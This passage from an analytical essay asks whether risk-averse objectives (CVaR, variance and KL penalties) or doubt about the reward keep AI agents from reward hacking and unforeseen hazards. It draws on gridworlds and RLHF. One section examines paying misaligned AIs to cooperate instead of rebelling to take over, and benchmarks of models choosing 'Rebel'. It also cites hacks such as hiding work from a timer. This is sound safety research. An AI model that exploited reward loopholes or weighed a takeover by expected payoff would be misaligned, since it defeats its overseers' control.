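A more recent study reports a large reduction in reward hacking. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of each action by a number that grows with uncertainty:

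score = μ / (1 + λ × (α × σ_m + β × σ_h))

Here μ is the mean estimate from five value estimators, σ_m is the disagreement among them, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. The constants λ, α and β are 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

The main test is a gridworld with a goal worth 10, a cost of 0.1 per step, and trap squares that pay 4 but that the designer doesn't want the agent to enter. The agent can enter a trap again and again. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard deep Q-learning agent (DQN) visited traps 4,289.5 times in the last 100 episodes. That is about 43 visits in an episode of at most 80 steps, much like the boat that goes back and forth over one arrow. The discounting agent made 274 visits, a reduction of 93.6%. (Elsewhere Singha gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid, so the ratio is steadier than the counts.)

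None of the nine baselines is averse to outcome risk, since none maximises the CVaR of its return or penalises its variance. Some are conservative in other ways. For example, one lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, and another limits a separately defined cost. The 93.6% figure comes from a comparison with four of the nine. Three of those four are conservative, and they visited traps slightly more often than DQN. Singha describes no random moves in the grid. If there were none, an agent averse to outcome risk would have had the same reason as DQN to collect from the traps.

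An ablation on the smaller 6-by-6 grid separates having doubt from acting on it:

| Agent | Trap visits |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Measures both uncertainties, ignores them when acting | 13.5 ± 2.8 |
| Discounts by annotator disagreement only | 9 ± 2.3 |
| Discounts by estimator disagreement only | 4 ± 1.5 |
| Discounts by both | 0 ± 1 |

The agent in the second row is uncertain about the reward but not risk-averse, and it does little better than the agent in the first row. This agrees with the lava grid result, where the risk-neutral robot with a posterior over rewards still drove through the lava.

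How far this result applies to unforeseen loopholes depends on where the uncertainty comes from. One simulated annotator has a noise level of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else, so the simulation marks the traps for the agent in advance. The value estimators receive no such marking, but they all learn from the same proxy. Their disagreement therefore measures uncertainty about the proxy return, not about what the designer wants, and Singha finds that it tends to fall as the agent becomes familiar with a state.

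The method also rests on the explicit assumption that the expected error in the reward is bounded by an increasing function of the two measured uncertainties. Under this assumption, the proxy must be nearly right wherever the estimators and annotators agree. The assumption fails for Alice's lava if nobody thought of lava, because the annotators will then agree with each other despite the error.

An agent can also avoid traps without doing the task. On the 6-by-6 grid, the discounting agent's true return settled at −4.0, which is exactly the total for an episode of the maximum 40 steps at −0.1 each. Reaching the goal would have added 10, so the agent seems to have avoided both the trap and the goal. It still did better than ordinary Q-learning, whose return was −19.8.

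The formula's effect also depends on where zero is set. Dividing a negative value by a number above 1 moves it towards zero, so uncertainty makes bad actions look better. With the constants above and both disagreements equal to 1, an estimate of −10 becomes −3.3 and scores higher than a −5 with no uncertainty. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values.

### Does CVaR withstand corrupted feedback?

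When people teach an agent its reward by comparing pairs of trajectories, some of their answers may be wrong or malicious. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study how such answers affect an agent that maximises CVaR. The agent's trajectory is compared with a fixed reference once in each of K episodes, and an adversary may flip up to C of the K answers. The agent's regret is the total CVaR it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start.

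Ni and Lai prove an upper bound on regret with two main terms. The term for ordinary learning grows with √(K/a), where a is the CVaR level, and the term for the flipped answers grows with C/a. Lowering a from 100% (the plain mean) to 20% multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the second by 5.

The dual form of CVaR shows that it can give a bad trajectory up to 1/a times the weight it has in the mean, so an error in that trajectory's reward can affect CVaR more than the mean. On the icy shortcut, suppose flipped answers lead the agent to value the ditch at 1 instead of 0. The mean rises from 9 to 9.1, but the CVaR at 20% rises from 5 to 5.5, five times as much.

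The algorithm gets its protection from giving less weight to comparisons in which the reward is still poorly known, so that no single flipped answer can move the estimate far. In a small simulated task with 20 flipped answers, 6,000 episodes and a CVaR level of 20%, the mean regret with this weighting was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack. With equal weights, it was between 5,367 and 5,505. Both versions used CVaR, so CVaR can't explain the difference.

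A larger upper bound doesn't imply larger losses, and the experiments include no risk-neutral agent, so this isn't evidence that CVaR agents do worse than risk-neutral ones under attack. A third version, which didn't allow for flipped answers, sometimes had lower regret than the protected ones. But with 80 flipped answers, its confidence set excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials.

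Ni and Lai's agent is also optimistic, rather than averse, when it is uncertain about the reward. In each episode, it picks the most favourable reward in its confidence set and plans for that. This is a sensible way to learn when each mistake does little harm and brings new feedback, but it would be a poor way to act near hazards such as lava.

### The missing experiment

One recent method does span all four combinations, for a different kind of doubt. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, have a learner predict a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is large where the training data contain few similar cases. One parameter is the CVaR level, which gives the plain mean at 100%. The other controls the size of the set, which at its smallest contains only the best estimate. Leaving each parameter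 at that value, or moving it part of the way towards its other extreme, gives the four cells:

| | Mean loss | CVaR of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single best estimate | Ordinary prediction | Ordinary CVaR |
| Set of plausible distributions | Worst-case mean over the set | Worst case over the set, applied to the tail |

Löhr and colleagues argue that neither parameter is enough alone. CVaR guards against distributions close to the estimate, and if the estimate is far off, the true distribution may not be among them. Their combined method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning with little loss in average performance. But the method accounts only for uncertainty about how likely each outcome is and takes the severity of each outcome as given.

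An experiment on the reward could be small, with one environment and one proxy. The environment needs some randomness, because without it the two agents with a fixed reward behave identically. The lava should also lie away from anything the proxy penalises, so that no agent avoids it just by keeping clear of a known danger.

For example, suppose a robot can choose among three routes. The ice route returns 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The lava route always has a proxy return of 8, and its true return is −12. The road always returns 7. An agent with a posterior thinks, as in the lava grid, that lava might add 5, add nothing or subtract 20, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A second map closes the ice route. The agents then score the routes as follows:

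| Agent | Ice | Lava | Road | Choice with ice open | Choice with ice closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed proxy, mean | 9 | 8 | 7 | Ice | Lava |
| Fixed proxy, CVaR at 20% | 5 | 8 | 7 | Lava | Lava |
| Posterior, mean | 9 | 8.25 | 7 | Ice | Lava |
| Posterior, CVaR at 20% across rewards | 9 | −2 | 7 | Ice | Road |
| Posterior, CVaR at 20% across rewards and slips | 5 | −2 | 7 | Road | Road |

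With the ice open, only the agent that is cautious about slipping drives into the lava. Every agent does so when the ice is closed, except the two that are averse to uncertainty about the reward. The last row shows a fifth agent, averse to both the risk of slipping and uncertainty about the reward, which takes the road on both maps.

The table already gives the result for an exact planner. The experiment is still worth running because trained agents often miss the best policy, as Bayesian REX apparently did in TrashBot, and because a real posterior has to be inferred from the proxy and the training map, whereas the table uses three numbers chosen for convenience. If a trained agent with a fixed proxy and CVaR avoided the lava on these maps more often than an otherwise identical risk-neutral agent, the cause would have to be something other than its objective.

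The experiment should also record how often each agent reaches the target. RAIL's arm spent only 2.1 steps in the uncertain region, but it also spent only 4.6 of its 200 steps on the target, so it may have avoided that region mostly by not doing the task.

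## When aversion to risky outcomes does help

Some methods that look like outcome risk aversion do protect against a wrong reward. Such a method would refute the weak form of the claim only if it applied outcome risk aversion to returns under one fixed, wrong reward and reliably kept the agent from exploiting that reward's loopholes. Making an agent that is certain of its reward avoid unforeseen states would be enough to refute the strong form.

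### When raters want different things

Most chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well. The score is a proxy reward, normally a single number for each response.

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Raters' choices often depend on information the model isn't given, such as the instructions they received. In one widely used dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A response that explains how to do something dangerous scores well on helpfulness and badly on harm, so its distribution is wide. Ranking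 responses by the low end of the distribution made the model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

This penalises spread in a score, as outcome risk aversion does, but the spread comes from reward uncertainty. It would disappear if the agent knew whether its designer puts harmlessness before helpfulness. RLHF also has little room for spread from random outcomes. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a language model's transitions are deterministic, because writing a word just adds it to the text.

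They ask which single number should replace a distribution of rewards r in training, and derive

effective reward = −β × log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E averages over the distribution. (This β is not the one that measured how good a designer Alice is.) The formula is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility with k = 1/β, so it has the same adversary, which here reweights possible rewards instead of trajectories.

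Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 10 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 8 and the variance is 16.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance / (2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −8 |

As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed, the effective reward equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues recover three rules that developers had been using with groups of reward models: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance rule can go wrong when the scores aren't normally distributed. In the last row, it gives the response a reward of −8, although no model scored the response below 0.

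The formula gives the same value whatever the spread represents. Suppose an alternative response gets a 7 from all ten models. At β = 2, the agent prefers it to the disputed one, which is worth 3.17. If the two low scores reflect doubt about what the designer wants, the agent is hedging against uncertainty about its goal. If a fifth of users want something different from the rest, it is hedging across people, and gives everyone a 7 instead of giving some a 10 and others nothing. But if the two low scores are careless raters' mistakes, the agent gives up a better response for no reason. If the response is a program that crashes on a fifth of computers, the spread is outcome risk.

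So the protection depends on how developers obtain the distribution. Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance helps only if it tracks real uncertainty about the reward. The usual way of training reward models works against this, because it gives a preference held with 51% confidence the same label as one held with 99%. Small groups of models also measure spread poorly. With five models, the relative error in the variance is about 71%. (The models may also agree with each other and all be wrong.)

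*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to RLHF with an ordinary reward model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as shifting the objective from expected reward to the low-return tail. The 2025 paper reports that its method earned the highest average reward of any tested on the least favourable prompts. This gain is useful if the reward model is right about those prompts. But if some stock phrase gets a high score on every prompt, it raises the average over the worst prompts too, and the CVaR agent will use it.

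Distributional reward models therefore don't refute the weak form, because an agent that uses one no longer has a single fixed reward. They do narrow its scope, because a method that its developers describe as risk-averse can hedge over goals, and the name of the risk measure doesn't settle whether it hedges over goals or outcomes. They also support the strong form slightly, since the protection comes from doubt about the goal.

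### Penalties that amount to hedging over rewards

Regularisation adds a penalty that depends on the policy itself, for instance on how predictable its choices are. Researchers introduced such penalties mostly to encourage exploration and keep training stable. Several theorems show that these penalties have the same effect as planning for the worst reward in a set.

The simplest case involves one state. Suppose the agent takes action a with probability π(a), and the true reward for each action differs from the proxy by an unknown correction. If the squares of the corrections add up to at most α², the lowest possible mean reward is

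mean proxy reward − α × ‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √(sum over a of π(a)²).

The worst corrections are proportional to the action probabilities, so they are largest for the actions the agent uses most. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove for whole MDPs that if the corrections in different states are independent, a policy's worst-case value equals its ordinary value with the resulting penalty subtracted in every state. A planner can then skip the search for the worst reward. They extended the method to uncertain transition probabilities and evaluated a policy on a 5-by-5 grid in 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds for the search.

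In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove more generally that the best policy under a regularised objective is also optimal, without regularisation, for some other reward function. An adversary chooses that function to minimise the agent's best achievable return plus a penalty for moving away from the given reward.

Whether such a penalty deals with loopholes depends heavily on the set of rewards behind it. The lava grid gives an example where it fails. We can treat the two routes as two actions, worth 6 through the lava and 2 by the detour. With α = 20, the set contains Alice's true reward, which subtracts 20 from the lava route and leaves the detour alone. The policy with the best worst-case mean still drives through the lava four times in seven. It scores −10, compared with −14 for always taking the lava and −18 for always taking the detour.

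The detour does so badly because the set also contains a reward that subtracts 20 from the detour. Nothing in the set makes lava more doubtful than the detour. As α increases, the robot's probability of choosing the detour gets closer to 50% but never exceeds it.

A more common penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a reference policy π₀. The standard RLHF objective includes it, usually with the language model from the previous stage of training as the reference. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which rewards this adversary can choose. If Δ(a) is the amount it takes away from the reward for action a, it must satisfy the following condition in every state:

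sum over a of π₀(a) × exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

(In the original paper, β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so the formula here is converted from that notation.) If the adversary cuts the reward for one action, it has to raise the reward for another. It can make larger cuts for actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

Alice's true reward only takes points away, so it is never in this set. Depending on the reference policy, the set can include a reward with nearly the same effect. Suppose β is 10 and the reference policy takes the lava route 1% of the time. The adversary may then cut the reward for the lava route by 20 if it raises the reward for the detour by 0.67, and the best policy crosses the lava 1.5% of the time. If the reference policy takes both routes equally often, the adversary can't cut the lava route's reward by 20, however much it raises the detour's, and the best policy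 crosses the lava 60% of the time.

Some of the rewards in such a set have nothing to do with dangers the designer overlooked. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where a pill gives a reward of 5 and stepping into water gives −1. Their reference policy takes all actions equally often. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water, so the agent there is hedging against the possibility that water is better than the proxy implies.

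A variance penalty on returns depends on how much the return varies, while regularisation depends on how the policy distributes its choices. The table lists the size of each kind of penalty for three policies in the lava grid. The reference policy for the KL penalty takes the detour 99% of the time.

| Policy | Proxy mean | Variance penalty, c = 0.5 | α × ‖π‖, α = 20 | KL penalty, β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
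| Always lava | 6 | 0 | 20 | 46.1 |
| Always detour | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Fair coin toss | 4 | 2 | 14.1 | 16.1 |

The variance penalty charges only the coin toss, because the two fixed routes have certain returns. The penalty of Derman and colleagues charges the coin toss least. Only the KL penalty separates the lava from the detour, and the information it uses to do so comes from the reference policy. (The variance penalty has an adversary as well, but that one reweights trajectories and leaves every proxy return as it is.)

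The weak form is unaffected, since these penalties aren't a form of outcome risk aversion. Whether the strong form holds depends on what counts as reward uncertainty. An agent with a KL penalty holds one reward function and assigns no probabilities to others, yet it can keep away from lava. If reward uncertainty means the agent's own doubt, this agent can avoid lava without any. If it also covers agents that merely act as though they were hedging over a set of rewards, then by the theorem of Husain and colleagues almost every regularised agent counts as uncertain, and the word "only" in the strong form excludes very little.

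### Aversion to gambling with resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes the most ambitious case for risk aversion as a safeguard. They want to protect against misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. They distinguish their idea from risk-averse reinforcement learning because the aversion applies to resources such as money and computing power, rather than to the return.

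Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that it has a 50% chance of taking over the world if it rebels, and that it ends up with nothing if it fails. The developers offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Its utility for wealth w is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

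that is, if x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. (Forethought rounds this up to $394.) Paid out over time to an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, it comes to roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI were risk-neutral, the developers would have to offer it about 98% of everything it hoped to seize.

The AI needs a smaller payment the more it trusts that it will be paid. If it thinks there is a 90% chance of payment, $82 is enough. A deal is also possible with a less risk-averse AI. With a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller, the AI is close to risk-neutral about sums like $1,000 and still prefers to cooperate for about $3.94 million.

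The choice resembles the one in the gamble grid, where the honest route happened to be safer. But here the developers make cooperation safer by paying for it, which makes premise 4 of the original argument false.

Developers can buy a risk-averse AI's cooperation only while rebellion is less likely to succeed than they are to pay. If an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of taking over and a 98% chance of being paid, no sum is large enough, because the offer's expected utility can't exceed 0.98 when the maximum utility is 1. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes that developers can strike deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which will then help to align the more powerful ones.

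More risk aversion isn't always better, either. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the coefficient of 0.01, it cooperates, but with a coefficient above about 0.07, it steals the $10, which is the same pattern as in the ice grid.

The proposal guards against gambles, but not against loopholes that work reliably. An AI with this utility has no reason to give up such a loophole unless it expects its developers to notice and stop rewarding it. Hiding work from the timer in *CUDA-L1* was presumably one example. The weak form of the claim therefore still holds, but if the worst thing a misaligned AI could do is a gamble, outcome risk aversion could prevent it while leaving many smaller loopholes open.

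### Can training produce this kind of aversion?

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that risk aversion carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this, RiskAverseOOD, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on astronomically large ones. Each test offered a choice between "Cooperate", a relatively high chance of a modest payment, and "Rebel", a lower chance of a far larger one.

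| Training of Qwen3-8B | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| Fine-tuning that includes exact ties between options | about 70% |

The aversion carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But the best-trained versions of Qwen3-8B still chose to rebel in roughly a third of cases. A safeguard against takeover would need a far lower rate, and Zhang and colleagues don't consider the method reliable yet.

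The models may also have learned the format of the questions more than the attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four newer models to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. The training prompts contained no menus of options with numerical probabilities. On test questions that departed from the benchmark's format, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on the benchmark's format. On the two Gemma models, however, training on the benchmark did as well or better.

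The character training had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles on every question close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues note that such changes could make the training less desirable. A preference for immediate rewards could lead an agent to exploit a fast loophole instead of doing a slower task honestly.

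Without special training, most recent models are close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the guaranteed number of tokens that each model valued as much as an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, the value that corresponds to exact risk neutrality in their setup. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so risk-averse that it often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict whether a model will exploit its reward when it acts as an agent. The same caveat applies to RiskAverseOOD.

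Other objections accept that the training works. An AI that dislikes risky rebellions may wait until it can rebel safely. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that such waiting removes "warning shots", the failed attempts that would alert people while they could still respond. The reply was that an AI could instead sell evidence of its misalignment, which would serve the same purpose without the damage. Such evidence does seem to convey the same information, but people might take a failed takeover far more seriously than a confession that the developers had paid for.

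### Avoiding the unforeseen without doubt

The strong form of the claim fails on a much simpler example. Suppose Alice gives her robot a list of the terrains in her tests and forbids it to enter any others. The robot treats the proxy reward as final and considers no alternatives. It still avoids lava on every map, because Alice didn't test on lava, so lava isn't on the list.

The rule expresses Alice's doubt about the reward, whereas the strong form is about the agent's own doubt. A robot with a posterior weighs the danger against the benefit, so it may cross an unfamiliar pavement to avoid a very long detour, while the robot with the list never crosses it, however long the detour is.

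A list of familiar terrains also gives no protection when a loophole consists of familiar parts. In the boat race, going back and forth over one arrow uses only squares that the boat crosses on a normal lap. A KL penalty works better here if the reference policy drives laps and rarely steps backwards. Driving laps and going back and forth both have a proxy return of 50, so even a small penalty for stepping backwards makes the laps score higher.

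In RLHF, the KL penalty is the usual way of keeping an agent close to known behaviour. Hahami and colleagues give the optimal policy, which chooses each response with a probability proportional to

π₀(response) × exp(reward / β).

If the reference policy never produces a response, neither does the optimal policy, however high the reward. If the reference policy produces it only rarely, the protection depends on β. Suppose π₀ takes the lava route once in a million times and the detour otherwise. The lava route's proxy return is 4 points higher, so the optimal policy takes it 0.3% of the time at β = 0.5 and 90% of the time at β = 0.25. A loophole with a large enough proxy reward can therefore overcome any fixed penalty unless the reference policy rules it out. Reward hacking remains common in RLHF despite the penalty. Hahami and colleagues recount how the reward model's score and a better measure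 of quality diverge as training continues.

Alice could also have the robot stop and ask her whenever it meets a terrain that isn't on the list. Unlike a robot that is uncertain about its reward, this one gains nothing from her answer, so she has to make asking a rule that the robot can't break for more reward. If she offers a bonus for asking instead, the bonus becomes part of the proxy and may create a new loophole, since the robot could collect it repeatedly by asking about the same patch of ground.

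A third approach uses an idea from Turner and colleagues, whose agent protects its ability to complete a range of future tasks. A designer could add a fixed bonus to the reward for keeping that ability. The agent would then avoid destroying itself in lava even if it were completely certain of its reward function.

Aversion to risky outcomes sometimes protects an agent from an error in the reward, but only when the new danger lies next to one that the reward penalises. This was the case with the shifted obstacles in the experiment by Chow and colleagues.

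The original argument must therefore drop the word "only", but its premise 1 still supports a weaker claim. If an agent's score depends only on the distribution of its proxy return, the agent avoids an unforeseen state only when reaching it happens to give a worse distribution. To avoid such states more reliably, the agent needs an objective or constraints that also use other information, such as a record of what the designer tested, a reference policy, or the designer's answers. A posterior over rewards is one way to use this information. Unlike a fixed rule, it lets the agent accept an unfamiliar risk when the benefit justifies it, and it gives the agent its own reason to ask the designer.

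## Where doubt about the reward fails too

In the lava grid, the cautious robot with a posterior took the detour because one of its three candidate rewards subtracted 20 points for crossing lava. Somebody had to include that candidate and give it a probability of 10%. If the list of candidates leaves out the true reward, or the robot draws the wrong conclusion from what Alice did, its aversion to doubt won't keep it out of the lava.

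### A true reward that no candidate matches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect inverse reward design to perform well only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a Lavaland robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values and whose reward is a weighted sum of the three.

Idealised colours show how badly this can go. Let the target be yellow (equal parts red and green), grass pure green and lava pure red. The target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, as in the original experiment. Since yellow is red plus green, every weighted sum that gets the target and the grass right has to value lava at

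1 − (−0.2) = 1.2.

The robot therefore prefers driving into lava to reaching the target. Every candidate that fits the familiar terrains gives lava a value of 1.2, so its CVaR is 1.2 at every level. More evidence about grass and targets would only make the robot more confident. Checking how well the candidates fit the training map wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they fit it perfectly.

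The remedy is a richer set of candidate rewards. Suppose the reward can also include a term for red multiplied by green, which is 1 for yellow and 0 for the other two colours. If this term has weight p, lava is worth 1.2 − p, and nothing in training determines p. The robot is now uncertain about lava, as it should be, and its prior determines how uncertain. Something similar probably happened in the version of Lavaland where the robot saw 50 numbers per cell. That reward was a weighted sum too, but rewards that implicitly penalised lava remained as likely as the proxy. The drawback is that a richer set also leaves the robot uncertain about more of the harmless things it meets.

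### Options that Alice never had

The posterior formula divides by a sum over all the proxies Alice could have written, so the robot has to assume what her options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when this assumption is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

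The same mistake can undo the robot's caution about lava. Alice's training map contained lava and she chose a proxy that ignores it, so the robot reasonably lowered its probability that lava is very bad from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 25,000. But suppose the software let Alice set rewards only for distance and grass. Her proxy would then ignore lava whatever she thought of it, and the correct probability would still be 1 in 10. A robot that believes she could have penalised lava wrongly takes the omission as evidence that she doesn't mind it, and drives into the lava.

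Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 gridworlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to her. The robot inferred her reward while assuming a different set of available routes, and then maximised the mean reward under its posterior. Regret is the true return it lost compared with a robot that knew the real set of routes.

| Routes the robot assumed | Was the best route available to the person? | Mean regret |
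| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the error usually made no difference. The large mean in the last row comes from a few disasters, one of which accounts for half of the total regret over 24 trials. These happen when the person's choice is the worst route on the robot's list. For example, a person who can choose only between two long routes through lava takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that she likes long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The robot in these trials was risk-neutral, but aversion to doubt would probably not have helped much, since most of the candidate rewards it still found plausible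 would have favoured lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the disastrous case less likely, and having the robot check its assumptions with the person. In the lava example, only the second suggestion helps, because the robot's set is already too large. (That example is unusual in another way. In the random trials, assuming too many routes tended to make the robot less sure than it should have been.)

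The robot also has to assume how people choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed the usual model, in which people are more likely to choose better options. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

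### The worst case compared with what?

Even with the right candidate rewards and probabilities, a cautious robot needs a zero point for its returns. In the lava grid, moving the zero point to the straight route made the cautious robot cross the lava. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* explains why, using an example with two actions.

Let φ be the features of an action, w the weights of a candidate reward, and φ₀ the features that count as zero. A risk-neutral robot scores the action as

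E[w·(φ − φ₀)] = E[w·φ] − E[w·φ₀].

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. A robot that plans for the worst candidate scores the action as

min over w of w·(φ − φ₀),

and the worst w can differ between actions. If φ₀ is the second action, that action scores exactly 0 under every candidate. The first action's score is its lead over the second under whichever candidate is least favourable to it. Suppose the first action is better by 100 points under 99 candidates and worse by 1 point under one. Its score is −1, so the robot takes the second action. If φ₀ is the first action instead, the second scores −100 and the robot takes the first. Whichever action is at zero wins, unless the other is better under every candidate.

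Alice's proxy can't settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features of the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so the zero point has to come from somewhere else. The three that they tried in Lavaland each express a different idea of what is safe. Suppose a robot can stay where it is, take a familiar route or take a new one. It has two candidate rewards, under which staying is worth 0 and 0, the familiar route −2 and 6, and the new route 10 and −1. The worst-case scores are:

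| Zero point | Stay | Familiar route | New route | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The starting state | 0 | −2 | −1 | Stay |
| Behaviour in training (the familiar route) | −6 | 0 | −7 | Familiar route |
| A normalising constant over all options | −10 | −12 | −7 | New route |

A robot that is very unsure stays put if the zero point is the starting state, and repeats what it did in training if the zero point is its training behaviour. The third zero point is the normalising constant, the logarithm of the sum of e^(return) over all options, which is close to the return of the best option. With this zero point, the robot roughly minimises how far its choice could fall short of the best option, which here means trying something new. A risk-neutral robot that finds the two candidate rewards equally likely takes the new route with any of the three zero points.

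Staying put would be a poor default for a car on a motorway. Repeating the training behaviour was the default that worked best in Lavaland, but it would be a poor choice on a map where the old route now crosses lava.

The zero point also mattered in Brown and colleagues' red-and-white gridworld, where the CVaR policy avoided red only when its return was measured relative to the demonstration's.

A simplified version with two candidate rewards shows why. The shortcut crosses one white and one red square, and the safe route crosses four white squares, as the demonstration did. The first candidate gives a penalty of 5 for each white square and 6 for each red square, while the second gives 1 for white and 10 for red.

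| Route | First candidate | Second candidate | Worst case, raw | Worst case, relative to the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut over red | −11 | −11 | −11 | −7 |
| White squares only | −20 | −4 | −20 | 0 |

When the robot evaluates raw return, it guards mainly against the first candidate, under which every long walk incurs a large penalty and a short walk over red limits the loss. Because the demonstrator would have incurred that penalty too, subtracting the demonstration's return cancels it. The robot then guards mainly against the second candidate, under which red is the real danger.

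A demonstration is a good baseline only if the demonstrator behaved well, and a robot can also follow it too closely. Brown and colleagues compared their method with LPAL, an older algorithm that plans for the worst possible reward relative to the demonstrator. LPAL also avoided red, but because it aimed to match closely how often the demonstrator visited each kind of square, it acted partly at random and didn't always finish quickly.

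### The pot of gold

The caution that makes the robot avoid unforeseen lava also makes it avoid unforeseen treasure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose the robot passes an unfamiliar yellow heap. It gives 80% probability to a reward under which collecting the heap gains 50 points, and 20% to one under which collecting it loses 20. Ignoring the heap is worth 0. The mean of collecting it is 36, but the CVaR at 20% is −20, so the cautious robot ignores it. It would do the same if the gold were worth 50 million points, because the CVaR at 20% depends only on the worst fifth of the probability, where the heap isn't gold.

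How much this matters depends on the job. Brown and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that meets a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum that meets a strange pattern on the floor can carry on. Their method therefore weights the mean by λ and the CVaR by 1 − λ, as in PG-BROIL. With the numbers above, the robot collects the gold if λ is above 0.36. In the lava grid, it still takes the detour if λ is below 0.58, so any value in between gets both cases right. But a designer who foresaw neither gold nor lava could not work out that range.

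Asking the designer is a better remedy, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected. If asking loses the robot one point, asking about the heap has a mean of 0.8 × 50 − 1 = 39, so the risk-neutral robot asks. The cautious robot doesn't, because in the worst fifth of cases the heap is harmful and the robot has lost a point for nothing. Asking therefore has a CVaR of −1, compared with 0 for driving on. In the lava grid, the cautious robot did ask, because a good answer could spare it the detour even within its worst fifth of cases. A robot that plans strictly for the worst candidate wouldn't ask there either.

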